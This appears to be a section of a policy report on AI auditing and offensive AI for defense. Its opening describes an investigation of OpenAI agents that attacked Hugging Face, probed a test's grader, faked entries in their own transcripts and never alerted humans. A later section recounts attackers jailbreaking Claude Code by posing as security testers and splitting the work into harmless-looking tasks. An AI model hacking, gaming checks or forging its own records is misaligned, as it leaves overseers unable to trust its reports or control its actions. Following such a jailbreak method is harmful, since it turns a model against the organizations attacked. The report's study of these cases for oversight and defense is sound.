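The best-documented outside investigation so far is METR and Redwood Research's, which examined the behavior of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI requested the investigation. No law required it, so its terms came from an agreement.

METR and OpenAI settled those terms on July 29, 2026. The terms listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period covered as June 26 to July 13. The investigators were not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes were adequate, whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, or how it arose in training. They could therefore describe what the agents did in much more detail than why OpenAI had failed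 to stop them.

The auditors had raw transcripts and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of the usual safeguards, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the research model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data.

OpenAI at first gave the investigators an incomplete set of transcripts. It planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages between agents. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the senders of only three of those fifteen in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30 percent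 of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to a likely sender. Their findings also changed, because they learned for the first time on this third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. An auditor who relied on only the first set would have missed this, even though every transcript in that set was genuine.

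In their final report, the investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, and less to steal answers. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, which were all small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it tried to.

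A single transcript often contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The three investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and might have misled the investigators in ways the investigators did not notice. METR is therefore less confident in these findings than in its findings about simpler incidents.

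Because of the limit on dates, the investigators also had no transcripts from the days when agents could most easily have altered the message board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained control of some of the company's systems. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators negotiated the wording that described the redactions. They could also state publicly whether they thought anything important was missing without explanation. This right is valuable because readers can't judge the importance of a deleted passage.

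OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The METR investigators didn't see that report before publication and didn't verify it, so their work shouldn't be taken as confirming OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR broader access. It set a useful precedent in an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by sharing both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could see what the redactions would withhold from the public.

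On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact some material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models work.

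A separate METR study, published on November 5, shows that deep access can reveal what redaction hides from readers of a public report. METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with non-public evidence and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

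Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. His concern is reasonable, but METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

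The study also matters for compliance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the study that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. A compliance auditor would have to settle this kind of dispute, and would need both the internal data and a threshold precise enough to apply.

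### When the audited company pays

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Illinois bans fees that depend on the findings, but doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer. It also leaves unclear whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest.

METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment for its reviews. But unpaid evaluators still need companies to let them in, so they can feel much the same pressure as paid ones. In METR's report on the OpenAI incident, the investigators acknowledge that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

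A state could make auditors less dependent on developers by choosing the auditor itself and paying with money collected from developers. Illinois already has a way to collect that money, because it will charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act. A state could also appoint auditors for fixed terms and adopt the 12-month employment ban that California dropped. A legal right of access would do more for independence than any of these measures, because a company couldn't punish a critical auditor by refusing the next visit.

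### A shortage of auditors

The industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audit as premature. They argued that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Latham & Watkins also expects few candidates for the auditor role at first, because financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence.

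*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to enter the field. It also argues that the audit is modest, since nobody has to decide whether a model is safe. This answers much of the objection. An accounting firm could check dates, approvals and contracts, and the Act allows it to hire safety researchers to judge the technical evidence.

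California's criteria for designated auditors are due by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have little time to use them. The shortage of auditors is also more serious for technical work than for compliance checks. If METR's staff spend 11 weeks studying one company, they have less time for the others. States could accept one good audit in place of several similar ones, as SB 813 encourages, which would give technical experts more time to test models and investigate incidents.

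### Audits of a company's own promises

An audit against a company's own commitments is easy to conduct and easy to pass if the company has promised little. The NYU center quotes one developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input". The company complies with that statement whether or not it consults anyone, so an auditor can't find a violation. Such audits could encourage companies to replace firm commitments with vague ones.

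The Illinois law limits this somewhat. A framework has to cover ten subjects, and a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Customers and journalists could then see that the company had dropped a promise. But the law doesn't set a minimum number of attacks, a required level of access for testers or a maximum acceptable risk.

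The NYU center wants companies to write concrete commitments and Illinois to issue guidance on what makes an audit adequate. It also urges other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves. For red-teaming, a concrete commitment might name the harms to test, the minimum time for outside testers and the result that would delay a release. An auditor could check all three, but people who test the model would still have to judge whether those choices were good enough.

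### Industry's part in writing the rules

New York's RAISE Act originally included an audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiations that, according to the NYU center, industry heavily influenced. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill while the trade groups opposed it. Developers can more easily support an audit of their own policies than one that could find their models too dangerous to release, though the two companies' support doesn't prove that the law is weak.

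The companies will also help shape California's standards. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the state must report the groups' findings to the legislature. Officials need the engineers because they know how testing works inside the companies and can point out requirements that would be impossible to meet. The law doesn't set the number of seats for each side. California could guard against one-sided advice by publishing each group's membership, the members' financial interests and any proposals the agency rejects.

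## Offensive AI built for defense

To find out whether AI can break into a network, a team has to build an AI system that can do it or get as close as possible. After the test, the team still has the system and the flaws it found. Deciding who may keep them is harder than deciding how to run the test, because the system and the flaws can be used for attack as well as defense.

### Why defenders build attackers

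The main reason to build offensive AI for defense is to find flaws before criminals do. The software around the invoice assistant, from its mail server to the bank's website, probably contains mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Whoever finds one first can repair it or exploit it, and an automated attacker can search far more code than a person can.

Offensive agents can also give a company's security staff practice. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes a study in which ARTEMIS, a system of up to eight agents, tested a live network of about 8,000 machines alongside ten human professionals. ARTEMIS outperformed nine of them and cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. At that price, a company could test its staff's ability to detect a realistic intrusion every month instead of once a year.

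Developers and governments also use such agents to measure what adversaries could do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the British AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. Such results give defenders warning before criminals have a model with the same skill. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

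### What the work leaves behind

Offensive work for defense produces attack tools, models with reduced safeguards, collections of exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) and findings about unpatched flaws. The table suggests a cautious rule for each.

| Product | Who may hold it | Who may use it | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with reduced safeguards | The developer and a few evaluators with strong security | Named testers in a sealed environment | Nobody, because its developer could not recall it |
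| Attack tool | Security companies and researchers | Anyone with permission to attack the target | Its maker, if defenders are likely to gain more than attackers |
| Exploit collection | Testers and the makers of the affected software | People who check defenses and repairs | Its maker, once most users have installed the fixes |
| Unpatched finding | The finder and those who can fix the flaw | The people who write and test the fix | The finder, after a fix or a set period |

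The rule for attack tools is the hardest to apply. The software around a model supplies much of its offensive power, so controlling only the models would not be enough. Shahriar and colleagues report that the models behind ARTEMIS often refused offensive tasks when people asked them directly, yet did the same tasks as part of the system. In another system, HPTSA, removing the software that coordinates its specialized agents cut the first-attempt success rate by a factor of 13. A criminal with a public model and a good attack tool may therefore not need a model with reduced safeguards.

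Under an existing software industry convention, people who find an unpatched flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best public evidence that automated attackers can help defenders comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Competitors built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code from real software, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws.

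DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. Some accounts give lower rates for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average.

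These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a company using only one would probably find fewer flaws. All the projects were written in C or Java, according to *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the competition. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But DARPA's figure is per task, not per flaw found, and presumably excludes the cost of the two years the teams spent building the systems.

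The follow-up results are more convincing because they come from software that people use. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to apply their systems to important software and work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this program ended in March 2026.

All seven teams agreed to make their systems open source. An attacker can use the part that finds a flaw and ignore the part that repairs it, so the release helps defense only if maintainers run the systems on their code before attackers do. Maintainers are more likely to do this when the systems are free and also write the patch.

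### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview more tightly, giving it to selected organizations instead of the public when it announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic (2026). By then, the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

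After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published more detail about them. The table gives the results up to May 22, 2026.

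| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical among those checked | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched among those reported | 75 |

The model rarely reported a flaw that didn't exist, but it often overrated the severity. Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings will prove high or critical, assuming the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. Some of the 530 reports had not been checked, because certain maintainers asked for the raw findings.

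Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the reported flaws. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers may have patched flaws without announcing it. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly on their own code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This suggests that a shortage of people to fix flaws now limits the benefit more than the model's skill does.

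In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic asked readers to trust it without details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's results are evidence for that claim, although the two Firefox tests may have differed in more than the model.

His complaint about missing details has held up better. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claim of 421 fixed findings with Anthropic's public ledger. The main list had 82 entries from one standard catalog of flaws and 77 from another, which account for at most 159 fixes. Unannounced repairs could explain the difference, but outsiders can't check that. VulnCheck still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

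### Spies who posed as testers

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes the clearest case of misuse. A group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state used the company's ordinary commercial programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded.

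The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was running defensive tests. They divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

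The disguise worked because testers and attackers make the same requests, and a model that refused them all would also block defenders, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July 2026. Anyone can type a false claim into a chat, so a developer needs some way to check who is asking before it relaxes its safeguards.

Much other work could also be misused. A survey by Shahriar and colleagues classes 60 of 113 systems that apply agents to security as offensive or broadly dual-use. One of the 60, MalGEN, generates malicious software so that researchers can test defenses. About half of its samples evaded every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Another, CVE-Genie, built working exploits for 428 of 841 publicly known flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

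These results show what the systems can do when researchers use them, but not how often criminals do. Attackers who keep their methods secret would not appear in such a survey. The low costs still matter, because a criminal who would once have had to pay an expert to exploit a flaw in the invoice assistant's mail server might now find it worthwhile to attack a small firm.

### Choosing who gets Mythos

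Anthropic argued in May 2026 that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It expected other companies to develop similar models soon. It restricted release to give the makers of essential software a head start.

The original partners maintain software that billions of people depend on, so a fix by one of them protects many others. But they didn't cover every hospital, water company or local bank that has its own software. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, focusing on power, water, healthcare and communications.

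Every new partner also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each organization has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 40 percent with 50 organizations and about 87 percent with 200. The true risk is unknown and surely varies between organizations, since a water company may have weaker security than Apple.

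According to news reports, unauthorized people have already used Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors. A list of approved partners therefore doesn't include everyone who can reach a model, since contractors, cloud suppliers and former employees may also have working accounts.

A developer can close a stolen account but can't disable a stolen copy of a model. This favors letting partners use the model on the developer's own servers, even though some partners will hesitate to send their private code there.

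Developers can also relax safeguards for individual users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work, such as penetration testing, without some of the usual restrictions. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. It planned to release the model broadly but judged that the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Approving individuals reaches more defenders than a short list of partners, but someone has to check each applicant and notice if an approved account is passed to someone else.

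### The PHP flaws

Security findings can leak, just as models can. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Defenders hope for discoveries like these, but news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready.

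A flaw is most dangerous between the day attackers have a working exploit and the day users install the fix:

exposure = day of installation − day of first working exploit

Suppose PHP's developers release a fix on day 14 and the company that hosts the invoice firm's website installs it on day 20. If attackers first learn of the flaw from the fix and need two days to build an exploit, the website is exposed for four days. If word leaks on day 5 and attackers need a week to find the flaw themselves, they have an exploit on day 12. The website is then exposed for eight days, and no fix is available for the first two.

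Even a leak with few details can help attackers, because they learn from it which software is worth searching. The fix helps them more, since they can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. CVE-Genie's results suggest that building an exploit from public information has become cheap. A company that waits a month to install updates may therefore be taking a much greater risk than it would have a few years ago.

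Defenders also have to act more carefully than attackers. Shahriar and colleagues found that 39 of 47 offensive systems could plan and finish a task with little or no human approval, compared with 5 of 35 defensive ones. This caution is sensible because a bad repair could take a website offline, but it slows defenders down.

To gain time, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others also temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. This outcome was much better than many had feared, but it doesn't establish that sites were fixed before attackers reached them, since some break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

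### Weaknesses in encryption

A weakness in encryption can be harder to repair than a flaw in a program. Users may have to replace the method in every device and service that relies on it, which can take years. Replacement also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. Governments take a special interest in these findings because their own secrets are at risk and their intelligence agencies break codes.

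Anthropic at first published its discoveries. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world is now choosing post-quantum methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. It is better to discover a weak candidate before billions of devices depend on it.

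In November, Anthropic took more care with a set of findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum cryptography. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) explains that the company first shared the findings privately with several cryptographers. When it published them on November 30, a group of outside experts released an assessment that found no practical break in current standards.

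Even so, the secret leaked. Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that a man who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of the paper's title on November 29. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning, almost 11 hours before Anthropic published anything. By then, rumors of a catastrophic break had been spreading for days. A private review can cause a panic if people know there is a secret but not how serious it is.

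OpenAI and Anthropic have kept other findings secret. In a joint statement on December 5, they said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the government and are not publishing their methods. On December 2, the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks codes and secures sensitive government systems, had advised the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

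### Should the research slow down?

Before any of this became public, the NSA had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), citing The New York Times, describes a request to suspend the research. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to do such work only through small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP.

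*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The risk of theft is the best argument for a pause, because a result can't be stolen before it exists. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new methods until the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will probably take longer.

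Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but she thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If defenders stop, an adversary may find the same weakness and tell no one. She also argues that people can trust a method only after experts have tried hard to break it. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

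Her argument is strongest against a long pause. A short one might still help if rivals are unlikely to make the same discovery before most systems have changed. Their chances are very hard to estimate, but OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, which suggests a third laboratory could too. The narrower request would still slow the work somewhat, but it fits better with her distinction between disclosure and discovery, because a small team can continue the research while fewer people know the results.

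The joint statement repeated Goldwasser's point about adversaries and did not announce a pause. AFP took it as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company paused. The companies did restrict access to the findings and tighten security around their strongest models, so they have already done part of what the NSA reportedly wanted.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or give the reasons. If he is right, the government has been using a power that the June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing expressly disclaims, and a company would have no public rule to cite in an appeal.

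### Five ways to control offensive AI

Open publication reaches every defender, including small firms that no company would choose as a partner. It also lets outsiders check whether a tool or finding is as good as its maker claims, which they have been unable to do for much of Project Glasswing. However, publication can't be undone, and attackers read it too. It therefore suits tools that repair the flaws they find, like DARPA's, and weaknesses in methods that nobody uses yet, like HAWK, but it would be reckless for an unpatched flaw in PHP.

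Vetted access gives the strongest tools to people who can fix important software, at a time when general release would arm criminals. But a private company decides who deserves protection, and competitors, critics and small organizations in poorer countries may wait longest. Identity checks would have made the spies' cover story harder to use in 2025, but they would not stop someone with a stolen account or a real job at an approved company.

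A licensing system would move those decisions to a public authority, which could set security requirements, inspect license holders and hear appeals. It could also bind developers that would never comply voluntarily. Deciding what needs a license would be difficult. If the rule covered every dual-use system, it would include more than half of the systems in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, many of them built by university researchers. Limiting it to the most capable models would miss the attack tools that make ordinary models dangerous. Criminals would not apply for a license, so the main benefit would be better security at legitimate laboratories.

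Governments can also use export controls to slow the spread of dangerous models and know-how to rivals. On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies and said one aim was to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It also exempts technology that is already public.

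These exceptions keep ordinary trade going but leave large gaps. A foreign hacker could still use a restricted model through a website, and a copy of a model that is already public can cross a border in minutes. Strict controls, however, could delay repairs, because many of Glasswing's partners are outside the United States and open-source maintainers live all over the world. If a researcher needed a license to send a finding abroad, the maintainer might learn of the flaw after attackers did. A government could avoid this by exempting reports to anyone who can repair the flaw.

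The most restrictive option is to let only governments do the most dangerous work. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. The NSA also has long experience of keeping secrets. But it collects foreign intelligence too, so it can benefit when weaknesses in other countries' systems go unfixed. If such an agency alone knew about a flaw in widely used software, it would have to choose between warning the maintainers and using the flaw to spy. A law that gave governments this role would need to set a deadline for telling the people who can fix the flaw, and give officials outside the agency the final say on any exception.
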